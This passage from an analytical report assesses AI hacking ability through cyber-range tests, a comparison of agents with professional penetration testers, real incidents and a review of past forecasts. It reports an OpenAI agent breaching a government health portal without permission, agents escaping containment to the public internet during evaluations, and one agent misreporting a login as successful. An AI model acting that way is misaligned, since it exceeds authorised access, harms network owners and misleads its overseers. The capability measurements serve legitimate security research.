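|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's equipment ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in twelve runs in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is probably above 78%.

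Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the intruder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits that AISI acknowledges. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if they already had a foothold. The network had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most companies' networks, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.

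People spent five months building the range, as Thesis9 points out, and some press coverage compared that with the five hours the model spent attacking it. AISI has no result for human attackers, so Zero Energy can't show whether machines have surpassed experts. It does show how quickly the models improved, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

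Real products are still harder for the same models. Irregular, the testing company, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 (38%), but none in the hardest category, and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's result is a large improvement, but far below the perfect record on Zero Energy.

A model's score can also depend on how recent the tested flaws are. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen information about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. In either case, a forecast based only on the first score would have overestimated how well the model exploits recent flaws.

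### Agents and professional testers on a live network

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten of these professionals $2,000 each to test a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They gave the same job to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, their own agent, which can divide its work among many copies of a model. The professionals could work for up to ten hours over four days, and the researchers scored only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run.

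Each valid finding earned points for difficulty and severity. Every critical flaw was worth 8 points for severity. Suppose that one is also worth 5 points for the difficulty of finding it and 5 for the difficulty of exploiting it. An entrant who exploits it scores 5 + 5 + 8, or 18. An entrant who only confirms that it exists loses a fifth of the exploit points instead of gaining them, and scores 5 − 1 + 8, or 12.

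| Place | Entrant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

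The better ARTEMIS configuration beat nine of the ten professionals. The one who beat it had examined the university's public systems before receiving the computer provided for the test, so the agent might have come first on equal terms. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it would have been second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. But ten people are a small sample, and an eleventh professional of the same general standard would have had an 18% chance of finishing in the top two.

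ARTEMIS was clearly less accurate than the professionals. They submitted 71 findings, of which two were invalid, an error rate of 3%. ARTEMIS had error rates of 18% and 45% in its two configurations. In one case it reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. An attacker may not mind such mistakes much, but an organisation that hires a tester has to check every report.

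Lin and colleagues highlight a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 configuration came seventh, while the one that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. A researcher also watched the agents at all times and could stop them. If that researcher earned $60 an hour, the second-placed agent cost about twice as much as a professional. Criminals could avoid the expense of supervision, since they have less reason to worry about damaging the network.

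ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw, reachable through a graphical interface, that eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server that people gave up on because their browsers would not load the page. Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It could apparently exploit these flaws but had trouble noticing them. A CTF puzzle makes noticing a flaw easier by guaranteeing that one exists.

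The study also compares results on the live network with results on contest problems. On the Cybench tasks, which come from CTFs, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 2.7 times as much with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. From the CTF results alone, the two agents would have seemed about equally good.

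No defender opposed the entrants. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Ordinary penetration tests last one to two weeks, so people might have done better with more time. The models are now out of date, though, and the study's agents would probably do much better with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Incidents on real systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. The breach proves that an agent can get into a government system without permission, which no contest could prove, but it doesn't show how well the portal was protected or how often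 an agent would succeed against similar portals.

Nobody has the count of attempts needed to calculate a success rate. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The rate would be about 1 in 53,000 if those cases came from a million tasks, but about 1 in 500 if they came from 10,000. The true number of cases is also uncertain, because OpenAI could publish only those it noticed and chose which to disclose. Criminals have even less reason to report their failed attempts, and their victims may never notice that an attack succeeded.

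It is also rarely possible to separate the machine's contribution to an incident from the person's. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* mentions an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work. With that share, the operation could have been nearly autonomous, or people could have done the few things that decided whether it worked.

In October 2026 security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They found two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). This is strong evidence that AI can help experts find serious flaws in widely used software. But it is unclear how much the researchers contributed, or how many other programs they and their colleagues audited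 without finding anything.

A CTF would have awarded the points as soon as one exploit worked, but what followed shows that a serious flaw does not always lead to widespread successful attacks. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The fixes and the restrictions may have prevented it, or attackers may have found the flaws hard to use.

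### Contest results beside the other evidence

The table puts these results next to contest results for the same models, in the order in which the models came out.

| Model | Contests and contest problems | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25th of 368 active teams in the ASIS qualifier, 2025 | 7th, 11th or 15th on the university network, depending on the agent, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Would have come 2nd in a university contest | 80% success at 16-minute tasks |
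| GPT-5.5 | Solved some of Hack The Box's hardest problems from one prompt, May 2026 | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, spring 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Captured flags 52% of the time against other AI agents, 2026 | Never solved Zero Energy; solved 34 of 226 real-product challenges |
| GPT-6 Astra | None known | Solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs; solved 86 of 226 real-product challenges |
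| GPT-6.2 Astra | None known | Solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, November 2026 |

The older models tended to do better in contests than outside them. GPT-5 beat 93% of the active teams at ASIS, but on the university network it beat only half of the professionals when run with the best agent and none when run with the worst. A year and several models later, GPT-5.5 could solve the hardest puzzles on Hack The Box but still failed most of its attempts on a small network without defenders. The time horizons fit this pattern, since the estimate from contest data was by far the longest of its period.

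One contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, gave useful early warning. The unplanted flaws that its systems found became known in August 2025, 14 months before the PHP fixes. Its targets were real projects, so it resembled the later event much more closely than a puzzle contest would have.

Since the summer of 2026, contests have lagged behind other tests. KAIST's agent came 18th of 21 in the Codegate final in July, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was beating a cyber range that GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten. An annual final is too infrequent to track changes that take four months, however good its problems are, whereas AISI can test a new model as soon as a company provides it.

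However, frequent testing helps only while the tests remain hard. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Two models reliably beat the Zero Energy range the first time it was used, so AISI can now use it to distinguish between them only by time and cost.

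### What contests leave out

Stealth is the largest omission, and it matters more in longer attacks. If a defender had a 3% chance of noticing and removing the intruder at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a model that could perform every step perfectly would still finish only 38% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would finish about 3% of the time.

Those odds protect a single organisation better than they protect everyone. If an attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and 3.4% of attempts succeed, a successful intrusion costs about $4,900. An attacker willing to hit any organisation could afford that. It would be a poor method for a spy who needs to enter one particular network without its owner detecting any attempt.

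Defenders who respond also change the problem while the intruder is working on it. Attack-defence contests include some of this, but every team knows it is under attack. A company's staff have to pick out an intruder from thousands of ordinary users, which may take days. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would give a better measure than either kind of contest.

With a flag, the player also knows exactly when the job is finished. On the university network, entrants had to decide what was worth pursuing. The best professionals often used one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on. Better planning would probably fix this, but a high score on problems with flags would be weak evidence that a model had improved in this respect.

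Contest rules specify in advance which machines a player may attack, but agents do not always stay within such limits. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations, including one of AISI's range tests, although the testers had intended to contain them. In a contest, this would lead to disqualification. A company running an agent against its own network could end up attacking someone else's. A criminal may not mind, so the same behaviour can make an agent less useful for legal work and more dangerous when misused.

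Test results also don't reflect the limits that companies place on access to their models. OpenAI reserves its most permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users, according to Thesis9, so most people can't use the abilities that AISI measured. Models with freely downloadable weights have no such restriction. Lyptus found that the best one it tested, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. If the same gap applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, anyone could be running a comparable model by about May 2027.

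## Dated forecasts and how they fared

Since the 1950s, forecasters have predicted when machines would beat the best people at chess, and later at Go and hacking. Many of those dates have passed, so we can check how far off they were and whether some ways of forecasting did better than others. We can only score a forecast that gives a date and defines success, and most early hacking forecasts lacked at least one of these.

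### Chess forecasts from 1957 to the 1980s

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces their reasons, which were that one computer played decent checkers, several could play rudimentary chess, and research was moving fast. Simon (1998) confirmed in an email that they made the prediction at a conference and published it the following year.

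When Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline passed, the best chess program had just beaten a player rated 1500. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after the prediction. Even then, a strict judge could have scored the prediction as wrong, because Kasparov's title was not at stake in that match.

David Levy, the chess master who commentated on the early computer tournaments, did much better. In 1968 he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He won that bet and another covering the next five years, by his own account in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. Soon afterwards, apparently in the mid-1980s, he correctly predicted that a program would first win a match against the world champion in 1997.

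Unlike Simon and Newell, who had almost no results to go on, Levy had decades of them. Programs rose from about 800 Elo in 1957 to 1500 in 1967, or 70 points a year. At that rate they would have reached 2800, roughly a champion's level, in about 1986. From 1967 to 1979 they gained about 500 points, or 42 a year, which would have brought them to 2800 in 1998. That near-perfect answer is partly luck, since measuring the gain from Schaeffer's figure of 1400 for 1970 gives 1991. That date is six years too early, but still much closer than Simon and Newell's forecast, which was thirty years too early.

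### Go forecasts before AlphaGo

Levy was less lucky with Go. He correctly predicted that no program would beat a professional in a match by 1994. From then on, he repeatedly said that machines would need until about 2035 to reach world-champion level, but AlphaGo reached it 18 years earlier. He reasoned that Go has 361 possible first moves, compared with 20 in chess, and that strong Go players could not explain to programmers why one position was better than another. Both points were true, but AlphaGo learned from examples, so it did not need the explanations. Levy also admits he had not anticipated that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would work on the problem.

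This forecast looks worse the later the date we measure it from. In 1994 Levy predicted a wait of 41 years, and the true wait was 23. He kept the same date for the next two decades, while programs improved by about a stone a year, so by early 2015 he was predicting a wait of 20 years when the true wait was about two.

He was not the only one. Scientific American reported that many people had expected the best Go players to stay ahead for at least another ten years, and quoted David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, calling AlphaGo's leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says the win came a decade before many experts thought possible. Forecasts attributed only to "many" people are hard to score, and DeepMind looks better the more surprising its success was. Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation was off by only a year, so the surprise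 was avoidable.

### What people said about hacking from 2014 to 2016

On 9 December 2014 Mike Walker of DARPA told a conference in Washington that "the world series of hacking will soon be won by a machine". His evidence, reported in Nextgov's *Why Even the Best Hackers Could Soon be Outsmarted by Machines*, was that automated tools had improved immensely in a few years and often found bugs that teams of programmers missed. He gave no date, but "soon" can't have meant 2016, since he thought then that any finish above last would be shocking. Twelve years later, no machine has won the DEF CON final on its own.

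Hackers at DEF CON in August 2015 were much more sceptical. Defense One's *Hackers to Military* asked several of them whether a machine would beat them:

- One, who was providing technical support for the contest, said "absolutely not". He thought some problems would always be beyond machines, such as logic errors, where a program does what its code says but not what its designers wanted.
- Michael Bilzor, an instructor at the US Naval Academy, said it would take at least a decade before machines could find and exploit every kind of flaw on any system.
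- An observer who had worked in a university's security centre guessed seven to ten years.

Walker told the same reporter that the contest would test whether machines had any chance at hacking when they couldn't win at Go or poker. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go seven months later, which removed one of those reasons for doubt before the contest took place.

The table shows how these forecasts fared, along with the guesses that Schneier and Brumley made around the 2016 contest. It uses five years as the meaning of Walker's "soon", which is a generous reading. An AI agent had beaten the median registered team in an open contest by March 2025, but none is known to have beaten the best teams by December 2026.

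| Forecast | Implied date | Scored against the median team | Scored against the best teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 2014 | By 2019 | More than 5 years too early | At least 7 years too early |
| Security-centre observer, 2015 | 2022–2025 | Right | At least a year too early |
| Schneier, after the 2016 contest | About 2026 | About a year too late | Probably slightly too early |
| Brumley, 2016 | About 2036 | About 11 years too late | Still open |

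The verdict in every row depends on the choice of opponent. The observer spoke only of a machine beating "a human", which fits the first definition better, but Walker clearly meant the second.

Bilzor's forecast of "at least a decade" was correct, and machines may need some time yet, because GPT-6 Astra still failed most of Irregular's challenges on real products. But the forecast was safe because it gave only a minimum, and it would have been equally correct if machines had needed 11 years or 100. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today’s cybersecurity risks* made a similarly safe prediction in 2016, that bots were unlikely to replace professional testers in the short to medium term.

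Schneier based his ten-year forecast on the core technologies improving every year while "humans would largely stay the same". The assumption about humans turned out to be wrong for contests, where people now use the same models when they compete. He gave up on the date in early 2022, less than a year before ChatGPT appeared, but it now looks better than he thought. He also predicted that China's military would be the first to learn how soon machines would matter. Outsiders can't check what it knows, but the public evidence since then has come mostly from American companies and the UK's AI Security Institute.

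### Brumley's three human strengths

In 2018 Brumley listed abstraction, intuition about where to look, and creativity as people's advantages over machines, and precision, brute force and scalability as machines' strengths. He didn't say when machines would catch up, but his list implies that they would stay behind the best hackers until they acquired the three human strengths. We can check how far they have acquired them.

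The forecast about intuition has held up worst. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test on an old version of the Firefox browser. The model started from one of 50 groups of crashes and had to turn a crash into a working exploit. Wherever it started, nearly every successful run ended up using the same two bugs, so the model was reliably recognising the most promising ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to pick out the same two bugs but couldn't exploit them, and it did better once the testers removed them. Its judgement about where to look was better than its technical skill, the reverse of what Brumley saw in Mayhem.

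Creativity is harder to judge. Language models, unlike Mayhem, can look for kinds of flaw that nobody programmed them to find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but noted that it had found no entirely new class of flaw, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Few human experts discover a new class either, so this is weak evidence that people are still ahead. Nobody has tested abstraction separately.

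### Four forecasts of one score

Forecasts became much easier to score once people made them about benchmarks. Cybench, the set of 40 CTF problems, is the best case because several groups predicted what its top score would be at the end of 2025. That score was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Forecast | Made | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
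| AI Digest survey, median | November 2024 – January 2025 | 62% | 20 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | February 2025 | 66% | 16 points too low |
| Metaculus, eight forecasters | February 2025 | 70% | 12 points too low |
| Dean | April 2025 | 80% | 2 points too low |

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the survey drew 421 respondents, though every question was optional. Most had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even this unusually bullish group greatly underestimated progress on the benchmark. The best score was 35% when they answered, and they forecast a rise to 62%, but it rose to 82%. On the item response scale, the forecast rise is a gain of 1.1 units of skill and the actual rise is 2.1 units, so they expected only about half of the actual progress. Epoch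 AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents left and found two likely mistakes. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its past scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extrapolated benchmark scores in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings by release date. These ratings came from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from Elo ratings. On older data for 38 models, this method had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores from release date alone.

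Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Mythos Preview reached roughly that level in April 2026, the earliest month in the interval. It solved all 35 problems Anthropic ran, ten times out of ten. Anthropic left out the other five for technical reasons, and the model would have needed to solve only one of them to reach 90% of the full set. The wait was about 14 months instead of the 22 the forecast implied. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the gains from letting models think for longer.

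The same method overestimated progress in software. It predicted a score of 87% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%. The survey's median forecast of 88% was also too high. Raising every forecast to correct for excessive caution would therefore have improved the hacking forecast but made the software forecast worse.

The errors in the table shrink with each later forecast date, so it is hard to credit the methods alone for the improvement. Dean had up to five months more information than the survey's respondents. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* also showed a handful of forecasters' estimate for the question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* at 70.3% in February, and that estimate later rose to 82.6%.

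### The hacking horizon in AI 2027

Dean (2025) wrote *Security Forecast* for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. His 80% forecast was for the best model inside any company, with ten attempts at each problem and at no more than the cost of human labour. Epoch AI's 82% is for a public result with one attempt. Including internal models and allowing ten attempts made Dean's target easier to reach, while the cost limit made it harder, so his forecast was probably more than two points too low. He also predicted 100% by December 2026, which Mythos Preview reached eight months early on the problems it attempted.

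Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon", a 50% time horizon based on how long a top team of five needs. The slowest Cybench problem took the fastest human team 25 hours. Since a CTF puzzle always has a solution, he assumed a real team would have to try about five approaches before one worked. He therefore equated a perfect Cybench score with a horizon of 25 / 5, or 5 hours.

| Date | Forecast horizon for a team of five |
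|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours |

Nobody has timed teams of five on a suitable set of tasks, so only a rough check is possible. If the work divides perfectly, five hours for the team equals 25 hours for one expert. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was finishing The Last Ones, a cyber range that takes an expert about 20 hours, in more than half of its attempts. That is only one network, but it suggests the December 2026 figure was about right or somewhat low.

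Dean reasoned differently in his forecasts for 2027, assuming that AI would speed up AI research a thousandfold by the end of that year. Going from 5 hours to 200,000 in a year, as he forecast, takes about 15 doublings, or one every 24 days, while the UK institute measured one every 4.7 months before Mythos Preview. His success with Cybench in 2025 is almost no evidence for a thousandfold speedup.

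AI Futures Project graded its scenario's other predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged that AI was already very good at helping people hack, but that its ability to hack alone was unclear. Hacking may have been the area where progress matched a forecast that was too fast elsewhere. The survey results fit this explanation. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that its staff predicted Cybench results particularly well, and that their worst misses came from expecting too much progress on software and machine-learning benchmarks.

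### Questions with a yes or no answer

On the forecasting website Metaculus, 489 people answered *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024). Their final forecast was a 1% chance, and no AI won. This was an excellent forecast by the usual scoring rules, but a forecast about a single year can be right without showing whether machines are close to overtaking people. In September 2025, less than nine months after the question closed, OpenAI's system beat every human team at the ICPC final.

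The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during 2025. The median forecast was a 60% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. The outcome depended on OpenAI's judgement as well as on what its models could do.

There seems to be no public forecasting question on when an AI will win the DEF CON contest, and one would be awkward to write. If the organisers never admit an autonomous entrant, the answer stays "no" however good machines become. Simon and Newell's exception for the rules was meant to solve the same problem. If hybrid teams count, one may already have won. A better question would ask when an agent will outscore every team on the problems of a recent final without human help in solving them, whether or not it officially takes part.

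### Three methods at three dates

A forecaster can reason from past cases such as chess, extrapolate recent results, or rely on expert judgement. These methods can overlap. Dean, for example, fitted a curve to Cybench scores and then used judgement to go beyond it. The record still gives some idea of how each method would have performed.

In 2016, the chess analogy gave dates from about 2034 to 2065. It is too early to judge those dates for the best teams, but for open contests they were at least eight years too late. Extrapolation gave no date, because Mayhem's match was the only data point. The experts did best, since Schneier's forecast of a decade and the observer's of seven to ten years were both reasonable. But nobody in 2016 could have known to trust them over Walker or the hacker who said "absolutely not".

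**In 2022**, forecasters had more past cases to use, but these gave an even wider range of dates. Of those cases, machines went from average to best human performance fastest in image classification and slowest in chess. Adding those two durations to the date of Mayhem's match gives a range from 2018 to 2055. There were still no new results against people to extrapolate from, and Schneier said he had "no idea". His answer described the evidence at the time most accurately, but it didn't help anyone who needed a date.

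**In early 2025**, extrapolation finally worked, at least for benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that models would reach 90% on Cybench about eight months later than they did. Epoch AI's later analysis of about fifteen hacking benchmarks found an error of similar size. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Forecasts with errors this size are still useful for planning. The contest results that Anthropic reported for Claude that spring ranged from nearly perfect to zero, so they did not help with forecasting. Expert judgement was less accurate than extrapolation on average, although Dean's combination of the two was the most accurate.

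This comparison makes extrapolation look better than it should, because forecasters used it to predict benchmark results only one or two years ahead, but used the games analogy to predict the defeat of the best people decades ahead. Simon and Newell also reasoned from the speed of recent progress, and their ten-year forecast was badly wrong. No resolved forecast shows that extrapolating from Cybench or a similar benchmark can predict when a machine will beat the best human team.

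Little evidence suggests that specialist knowledge would have closed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared domain experts with "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Both groups answered 38 questions about AI and other risks in 2022, and they were about equally accurate overall.

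### Where hindsight enters

How forecasts turn out affects which ones people remember. Simon and Newell's is famous because it failed, and Levy's is memorable because he picked the right year, 1997. If 20 experts had each picked a year at random from a 40-year period, there would have been a 79% chance that at least one landed within a year of the right answer. Finding one accurate forecast afterwards is therefore weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

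Hindsight also affects the choice of reference class. Programming contests now seem the natural comparison, and the speed at which machines rose through them gives an estimate of autumn 2028. That estimate relies on the ICPC result of September 2025, so nobody could have calculated it at the start of that year. In 2016 the natural comparison was chess, and the evidence available then gave forecasters no reason to prefer image classification.

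The definition of success is the easiest part of a forecast to adjust afterwards. Schneier wrote that AIs would "routinely beat the humans", without saying which humans or in which contest. His ten-year forecast can therefore be defended by citing BSidesSF in 2026, where agents solved almost everything, or rejected by citing the Codegate final four months later, in which, 유 reported, an agent came 18th.
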